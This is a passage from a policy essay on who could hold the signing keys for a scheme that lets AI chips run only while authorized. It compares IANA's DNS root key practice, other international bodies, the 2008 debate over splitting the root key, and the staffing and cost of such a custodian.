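*H* will grow as economies come to depend on AI. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt the work built around it overnight, though security companies sell preparation for such emergencies. Nobody has measured the cost of stopping most of the world's AI chips. The Gulf strikes interrupted payments, but they are only a rough guide because the sites provided general computing and the damage was regional. As *H* grows, a default that is sensible when engineers design a chip could be wrong by the time the chip wears out.

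Halting by default would also make the custodian a military target. A country that depended on locked chips less than its enemy did could gain by bombing the signing sites. The US military already runs a version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud. A government that relies on AI in a war is unlikely to accept chips that stop when an enemy destroys a building in a third country. It would hoard unlocked chips beforehand or seize the custodian, and either would weaken the scheme in peacetime too.

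Running by default has a comparable weakness. A government that disliked a halt could escape it by silencing the custodian and blaming the war.

Continuing for a fixed period after contact is lost is a better rule than stopping at once or continuing indefinitely. The officers or the reserve holders would release stored authorizations for perhaps four to eight weeks, provided no halt was in force, and the chips would then stop unless somebody with authority had renewed the decision. An attacker who wanted a halt would have to keep the custodian silent for that whole time, and one who wanted to avoid a halt would gain only those weeks. But eight weeks is a third to a half of a four-to-six-month training run.

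Chip designers could reduce that last danger by giving the reserve a weaker key. In Petrie's design, each licence adds a set number of operations to a chip's allowance. A licence signed with the reserve key could add a tenth as many. A training run that normally takes four to six months would take more than three years on the same chips. Existing models could keep serving the most urgent users at a tenth of the usual capacity. An owner with ten times as many chips as a training run needs could still finish it on time, so the designers would have to guess the size of the largest fleets years in advance.

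## Which existing bodies could do the work

Nobody has ever authorized the world's AI chips, so anyone choosing a custodian would have to judge the candidates by the keys they already look after. The work comes down to seven requirements:

1. experience of guarding a signing key whose theft would do serious harm
2. a record of signing on a fixed schedule
3. officers who don't all answer to one employer
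4. signing sites in more than one jurisdiction
5. legal protection against the state that hosts it
6. equipment that no single state can cut off
7. audits that outsiders can read

The test covers only whether a body could do the work, so a body that met all seven requirements might still be the wrong one to trust with the power.

### The DNS root key

IANA has the best-documented record. An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) does IANA's work under contract, including the root key ceremonies. The root has been fully signed since July 2010, according to *Commerce Department, ICANN and VeriSign Deploy New Technology* (2010) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the US Commerce Department agency that oversaw the root at the time. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists 16 documents that put its published practice statement into effect, including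 plans for replacing the key in an emergency and for handing the whole role to a successor.

| Requirement | Finding | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| high-value key | shown | root signed since 2010 | NTIA |
| regular signing | partly shown | four ceremonies a year, but none weekly | IANA's ceremony records |
| separate officers | shown | three of seven, from separate organizations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign | IANA |
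| several jurisdictions | not found | both sites are in the United States | IANA's ceremony records |
| legal protection | not found | ICANN is a Californian corporation that must follow US sanctions law | ICANN's guidance to applicants |
| independent suppliers | not found | the policy covers two makes of HSM, Keyper and Thales Luna, but ties both to US–Canadian certification | IANA |
| public audit | shown | published policies, logs and footage | IANA |

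IANA fails some of the requirements, in each case because it is an American organization. ICANN could open a third site in Switzerland, but a US court could still give orders to the company that ran it.

IANA's policy requires it to be able to hold a ceremony with at least 30 days' notice, whereas a custodian that holds weekly sessions might have only two or three days to recover from a failed one. The policy also bars signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. In a disaster, IANA can stockpile signatures for a longer period only if Verisign consents and senior executives at both organizations approve. A chip custodian could usefully copy this rule by requiring a second organization's consent before it signs further ahead than usual.

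PTI's own staff run the ceremonies and carry copies of the key between sites, but other organizations do much of the supporting work. Verisign does the daily signing, commercial manufacturers supply the HSMs, and outside auditors check the records. In IANA's 2009 design, the company that owned the data centre controlled access to the cage around the safe room, while ICANN controlled the safe room and its contents. A custodian that rents such space depends on its landlord to let the officers in.

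### What the other candidates sign

The other candidates are unrated because their key policies have not been researched in the same detail. The table is based on general knowledge of what each body does, so it can't show how well any of them guards its keys, and any of them may do better than the table suggests.

| Body | What it signs or certifies | Who does the work | How this differs from authorizing chips |
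|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | a list of the national keys used to check electronic passports | ICAO, with contractors running the directory | a late list delays new keys but stops nothing |
| nuclear test-ban organization (CTBTO) | keys of monitoring stations, which sign their own data | CTBTO staff, with local operators at most stations | one lost key affects one station |
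| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | records from its cameras and electronic seals at nuclear sites | IAEA inspectors, using equipment from commercial makers | a signature proves that a record is genuine |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | a shared directory of the keys behind countries' digital health certificates | WHO, on technology first built for EU COVID certificates | each country signs its own certificates |
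| EU trusted lists | a list of the national lists of approved signature providers | European Commission and national regulators | each list can stay valid for up to six months |
| EU satellite navigation (Galileo) | navigation messages | an EU agency and an operating company under contract | receivers can ignore the signatures |
| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | payment and gold orders for central banks | its own banking staff, partly over SWIFT's network | each order moves one customer's assets |
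| SWIFT | certificates for banks, which sign their own messages | its own staff and data centres | each bank holds its own key |
| commercial certificate authorities | website certificates and lists of cancelled ones | their own staff, with outside auditors | browser makers can drop a failed authority |
| chipmakers | firmware for their chips | their own staff, and computer makers for some firmware | no signature falls due on a fixed date |

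Most of these bodies vouch for keys that somebody else uses. That work requires care, but it gives them little practice at producing signatures that other people's machines depend on.

Galileo comes closest to a broadcast authorization. Since July 2025 its satellites have officially offered data that lets any receiver check whether a navigation message is genuine. Every receiver gets the same broadcast, and the system releases a new verification key every 30 seconds. Receivers store one short digest that covers 16 public keys, so the operators can move to a fresh key without changing the receivers. A hardwired chip would need similar spare keys. Galileo has control centres in Germany and Italy, but it still had an outage of nearly a week in July 2019, before the signatures existed. An outage that long would put a custodian that issues weekly chip authorizations at serious risk of causing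 an unwanted halt.

The CTBTO and the IAEA have a rarer kind of experience: running signing equipment in places that a suspicious government controls. CTBTO stations, spread across about 90 countries, sign their seismic or radiation data so that the host country can't alter it unnoticed. IAEA cameras have to do the same in plants whose owners might want to hide something. Either body would know how to tell whether someone had tampered with a sealed device in a foreign building, but neither has had to protect a single key that devices everywhere depend on.

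Commercial certificate authorities have most of the practical skills. VeriSign, a large authority, kept its keys in HSMs behind four layers of physical checks, including hand and retina scans, according to its *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008). It had a main site in California, two disaster recovery sites, regular outside audits and a 118-page statement of practices. Industry rules already require authorities to renew the list of cancelled website certificates at least every seven days, though software does the signing.

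Certificate authorities have the most relevant experience for per-chip licences, but on a smaller scale. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, was issuing about ten million certificates on a busy day by late 2025. Under Petrie's assumptions, a licensing body would need to issue 200 times as many licences. Certificate authorities also have no immunity and a mixed record. The Dutch authority DigiNotar went bankrupt in 2011 after an intruder issued hundreds of false certificates, and eMudhra passed two audits while using the number 4 as a private key.

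Chipmakers know better than anyone how to put a public key into silicon, and they have seen private keys leak. In 2023 a ransomware gang broke into the computer maker MSI and published its files, which included private keys for Intel's Boot Guard, a feature that checks a computer's firmware as it starts. The matching public keys are burned into fuses on the affected machines, so nobody can replace them. A chipmaker also has a commercial interest in keeping its customers' chips running, and, like any other company, it can be given orders by a government.

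SWIFT has good continuity. It operates from data centres in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and thousands of banks rely on it every working day. However, it lacks legal immunity and has to follow Belgian and EU law. The BIS has immunity and experience of handling valuable orders, but its gold transfer of 1939 suggests it might carry out an improper order that looked correct.

National AI institutes test models, so they would have to build nearly everything needed to hold the keys. An institute could get help from the signals intelligence agency that makes keys for its country's armed forces, but each institute belongs to one government, and other countries would hardly regard the result as independent. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, publishes the standard format for digital certificates and has the legal protections of its UN status, but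 it would still need vaults, officers, engineers and a working schedule.

Proposals for a pause have paid little attention to whether existing bodies could do this work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a "Compute Pause Button" that could include licences checked by offline chips. It does not assume the institutions are ready, and it takes the IAEA's work against nuclear proliferation as one of its models. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants and reports what it finds, but it can't switch them off.

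### The 2008 plan to split the DNS root key

Governments and engineers have already argued about who should hold a key of worldwide importance. NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name* (October 2008) sought public comment on how to sign the DNS root and set out six models. The models divided the work between a root key operator, which would hold the top key, and a root zone signer, which would use a second key for daily signing. In all six, NTIA would authorize changes to the root's keys.

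| Model | Who would hold the top key | Who would sign the root zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a third party | Verisign |
| 2 | a third party, which would also make the daily key | Verisign |
| 3 | a third party | the same third party |
| 4 | ICANN | ICANN |
| 5 | Verisign | Verisign |
| 6 | several operators under a k-of-n rule | depends on which other model it is combined with |

Model 4 closely followed a proposal from ICANN. ICANN (2008) argued that the organization that checks changes with the operators of top-level domains should also sign the result, so that nobody could alter it on the way to another organization. Like Verisign's own proposal, Model 5 kept the daily signing at Verisign, but Verisign wanted to split control of the top key among the 12 organizations that run the internet's root servers.

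Verisign wanted key holders who were neutral, trustworthy, uncontroversial and competent. It considered the root operators ideal, since some had served for over 15 years and they had no stake in the root zone's contents. Because the operators lacked secure facilities, Verisign offered to store and operate the key for them as a contractor.

Under Verisign's plan, each operator would receive a green plastic key with a chip inside and choose a PIN. The hardware security module would sign only after a set number of operators had inserted their plastic keys, one at a time. Verisign suggested setting that number at one fewer than half the operators present when the signing key was created, which would give a 5-of-12 rule if all of them came. The operators would meet in California once a year to sign 12 monthly sets of keys in advance. Verisign would store the signed sets and use each one when it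 fell due.

A subcontractor in Verisign's position has a great deal of practical control over the key. Verisign wrote that the role would give it no special control, but that was true only of the formal rule. The green keys contained only a serial number to identify the holder, and the private key stayed on tokens in Verisign's safes, though operators with secure storage could have received copies. Verisign would also have supplied the room, the computer and the procedures. The arrangement would be worse for a chip key, because once the operators had gone home, the contractor would hold a year's authorizations and the operators could no longer enforce a halt.

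The threshold was also too low for a key meant to be hard to capture, because two rival groups of five could each have signed without the other. Nine of the 12 operators were based in the United States, so the US government could have forced a signature by coercing five of them, or blocked one by coercing eight. The three foreign operators, whom Verisign described as providing international representation, could have done neither, so they gave other countries no protection.

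The documents differed on what splitting a key meant. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, the diagram for the sixth model, shows each operator holding a piece of the key, with enough pieces able to "reconstitute" it. NTIA's notice also cites work on threshold signatures, in which nobody rebuilds the key. Verisign proposed keeping the key whole behind a lock that takes several people to open. A 5-of-12 rule protects against different thieves under each method, so a treaty on chip keys should specify the method as well as the numbers.

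### Objections to sharing the key

Nominet's *DNSSEC* (2008), a response from the British domain name registry, objected that more steps or operators would add complexity without improving oversight. NTIA's notice also accepted that more participants would make the key harder to manage, so it applied the k-of-n rule only to the top key, which would be used less often. This problem is harder for a chip custodian, which must use its top key every week unless it signs in advance.

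Wheeler (2008), in *Enhancing DNS Security*, objected to sharing one key between a few operators because no single party has the trust of every country. In his view, each country should sign the DNS root, alone or with others, and each user's software should decide which signatures to accept. He thought countries would agree more readily if they knew they could withhold their signature.

Wheeler's plan, like Buterin's, has the advantage that no body has to give up its own key or trust a shared machine. However, Wheeler's users choose their signers, which wouldn't work for chips because an owner facing a halt would choose the country that was still signing. The chips therefore need a fixed rule about whose signatures count, and negotiators must agree on who the signers are.

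Other commenters cared more about speed. Hoffman (2008), in *Comments regarding the signing of the DNSSEC root*, wrote on behalf of seven internet technologists that it hardly mattered whether IANA or the root operators signed the root, as long as one of them started soon. The group said users already trusted both, but warned that many would distrust a government agency, a UN agency or a multinational agency created for the purpose.

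This is a serious objection to a new body for chips, although the two cases differ. Internet providers could refuse to use a root key they distrusted. Lamb, presenting ICANN's side, noted that such a key has no value unless everyone agrees to trust it. The owner of a locked chip has no such choice, so the custodian needs the goodwill of technicians less than the consent of the governments that would require the locks. It would still need to recruit good engineers, and many of them may feel as Hoffman's group did.

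### What the US government chose

NTIA did not adopt the plan to share the key between institutions. In late May 2009, ICANN's chairman, Dengate Thrush (2009), wrote that the Commerce Department had decided to give Verisign the daily key and wanted ICANN and Verisign to work together on the top key. He asked that ICANN manage the top key. On 3 June, NTIA announced the joint effort, which it called an interim approach (*Commerce Department to Work with ICANN and VeriSign*, 2009). Later that month, slides by Heineman (2009), an NTIA official, showed ICANN taking the lead in managing the top key in consultation with Verisign, subject to the department's approval.

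ICANN still uses several key holders, but they are individual volunteers from the internet community rather than the 12 institutions Verisign had wanted. Using volunteers made the signing more trustworthy without making ICANN negotiate with 12 organizations, but it left one institution, under one country's law, in charge of the buildings, equipment and schedule.

NTIA's *Availability of Testing and Evaluation Report and Intent To Proceed* (2010) records that ICANN and Verisign submitted their test results on 31 May 2010. Full deployment followed in mid-July, 21 months after the consultation opened. It took that long even though only one government was making the decision, two experienced contractors were already in place, and ICANN and Verisign had been testing the software before the consultation. A treaty body that had to find sites in several countries would probably take much longer.

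The interim division of work between ICANN and Verisign has lasted 16 years. Only NTIA's power to authorize changes has ended. NTIA gave it up in 2016 after years of complaints from other governments about one country's role. Negotiators should assume that any temporary custodian for chip keys could become permanent, especially if its public key is built into the chips.

### Three existing bodies signing separately

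The simplest way to set up Buterin's scheme would be to give a key to each of three existing organizations, such as ICAO, the CTBTO and the WHO. They already have premises, payrolls and legal protection. Each could choose its own equipment and would never have to share a secret with the others.

Some of the candidates share risks, which narrows the choice of three. The IAEA and the CTBTO have their headquarters in the same complex in Vienna, so one police cordon or power failure could affect both. The UN agencies also depend on many of the same governments for money. The WHO lost one of its largest sources of funds when the United States left in January 2026. A body cutting staff for its main work would struggle to pay for a signing operation that must run every week without fail.

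Holding a chip key would also put each body's main work at risk. If the IAEA refused to sign, a government could retaliate by shutting out the agency's nuclear inspectors. If ICAO refused, the government might stop cooperating on passports. A hostile state would know that each body had to weigh a halt against damage to a mission unrelated to AI.

Contractors could undermine the arrangement even if the formal rule stayed the same. None of these organizations has a large team that specializes in guarding one signing key, so each might hire a company to do it. If all three hired the same company, the three signatures would come from one set of engineers and perhaps one building, much as Verisign would have operated the key for 12 root operators. The treaty should require each organization to use a different contractor and forbid contractors from supplying the officers.

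### One new body

A new organization could be designed for the job, with five sites that each hold one share of a threshold key and no more than two sites in any bloc. It could choose suppliers from several countries and hire officers solely for this work. Because it would have no other mission, a state could not punish it by attacking unrelated work.

The drawback is that every share would depend on the same director, budget and governing council. A quorum of sites protects against a bomb or a corrupt local team, but not against a council that orders all five sites to sign. The governments would also have to agree on a treaty before the organization could start. The CTBTO offers a partial way around this. Its treaty has never come into force, but a preparatory commission has existed since 1996 and has built most of the monitoring network. A preparatory body for chip keys could likewise hire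 staff and equip sites while negotiations continued.

A new body would have no record of signing on schedule, but it could build one before anything depended on it. It could publish a signature every week with a practice key for two years while engineers designed the chips. Outsiders could see whether it missed any of the 104 deadlines. Existing bodies should do the same, because none of the international organizations among the candidates is known to have signed by hand every week.

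### Technical operators acting on instructions

In the third arrangement, political bodies decide and technical organizations sign. Nine operators might each hold one share of a threshold key, with five shares needed to sign. Every week, three international bodies would send the operators a signed instruction to continue. If any of the three declined, the operators would sign nothing.

Many organizations outside the United States could serve as operators. Many of the registries that run national internet domains sign their own part of the DNS. Those of Sweden, Puerto Rico, Bulgaria and Brazil were doing so by the time of NTIA's 2008 notice, almost two years before the root was signed. Universities, certificate authorities and members of the drand network have similar skills. If no state or bloc had more than four of the nine operators, none could force or block a signature through its own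 operators alone.

Losing a political body's key would do much less harm here than in Buterin's scheme, because the political bodies' keys aren't built into the chips and the operators can accept a new one after a theft or an accident. The operators can also use resharing to replace an operator without changing the chips.

This arrangement gives the political bodies a weaker veto than Buterin's scheme, in which the chip enforces each body's refusal. Here the chip checks only one signature, which five dishonest operators could produce against the wishes of all three political bodies. Most operators would also be ordinary companies or national institutions, without immunity. Anyone who fears a captured or careless political body will probably prefer the operators, while anyone who fears collusion between technicians or their governments will want the three separate keys.

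The table compares the arrangements, assuming that every site has five officers and that any three of them can use what is stored there. The existing bodies and the new body each have five sites and need signatures from three sites. The last column assumes that each site is unavailable in 2% of weeks, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Institutions needed to force a signature | Institutions needed to force a halt | Officers needed to force a signature | Officers needed to force a halt | Chance of missing a week in a year |
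|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three existing bodies, 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 27 | 9 | 1.2% |
| one new body | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.4% |
| nine operators, 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 0.002% |

The nine operators would be far less reliable in practice than they look, since they might share software and would all wait for the same weekly instruction. If one of the three political bodies failed to send it, the operators' spare capacity would not help. An attacker could also force a halt by coercing a single political body, as under Buterin's rule. However, an accident at one signing site is very unlikely to stop the chips.

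On capacity alone, the operators could probably start soonest, because they would be extending work they already do. Three existing bodies would offer the strongest barrier to a wrongful authorization but would have the most to build. A new body would be the easiest option to design well, but also the easiest to capture completely.

### Staff and cost

ICANN's *IANA FY26 Operating Plan and Budget* (2025) allots PTI $11.7 million and the equivalent of 23.8 full-time staff for the year. This covers all of IANA's work, most of which doesn't involve keys, and there is no separate line for signing, so PTI's share of running the root key costs less than $11.7 million a year, and probably much less. The budget works out to about $490,000 per full-time equivalent, including travel, outside services and administration.

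A weekly custodian would need more people than IANA does for its four ceremonies. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- Each site has ten support staff, which is what IANA's rules imply for a site that shares nobody with another, and five officers.
- Each of these 15 people works two days a week on signing, one for the session and one for preparation and maintenance. That is equivalent to six full-time staff.
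- Each of the three existing bodies, and the new body, also needs 15 full-time engineers, security staff, auditors and lawyers.
- The new body needs another 40 people for management, finance and diplomacy, which existing bodies already have.
- Each of the nine operators needs three full-time engineers in addition to its site staff, and the political bodies share an office of ten.
- Every full-time post costs $490,000 a year.
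- Two guards are on duty at each site at all times. This takes about ten guards per site, at $100,000 each.

| Arrangement | Sites | Full-time equivalent staff, without guards | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| three existing bodies, two sites each | 6 | 81 | $46 million |
| three existing bodies, five sites each | 15 | 135 | $81 million |
| one new body | 5 | 85 | $47 million |
| nine operators | 9 | 91 | $54 million |

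These rough figures leave out construction, HSMs and protection for the officers' families. The least certain assumption is that everyone at the sites works two days a week. If they worked four, the most expensive arrangement would need 225 full-time staff and cost about $125 million a year. For comparison, the CTBTO runs its worldwide monitoring network on roughly $130 million a year with about 300 staff.

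Even the higher estimate, $125 million, is only about 0.4% of the $30 billion that a million chips would cost at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier. Having two sites per body instead of five would save $35 million a year, but that is a poor reason to accept a higher risk of accidentally halting all the chips.

The reliability of funding matters more than the amount. ICANN pays for PTI out of an expected income of about $150 million a year, so a single member state can't stop the ceremonies by withholding its contribution. UN agencies usually lack this protection. A small fee on each new chip, paid into a reserve that covered several years of signing, would give a chip custodian similar security. At a million new chips a year, a fee of $125 per chip would cover even the higher estimate.

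Per-chip authorization would cost more because the signing service must run around the clock. Keeping two engineers on duty at each of two data centres takes about 20 people, and the custodian would also need staff to register owners and check that they had declared all their chips. The IAEA's safeguards department does comparable work with nuclear material, on a budget of more than €150 million a year. If checking chips took as much work, inspection would cost more than running the signing service.
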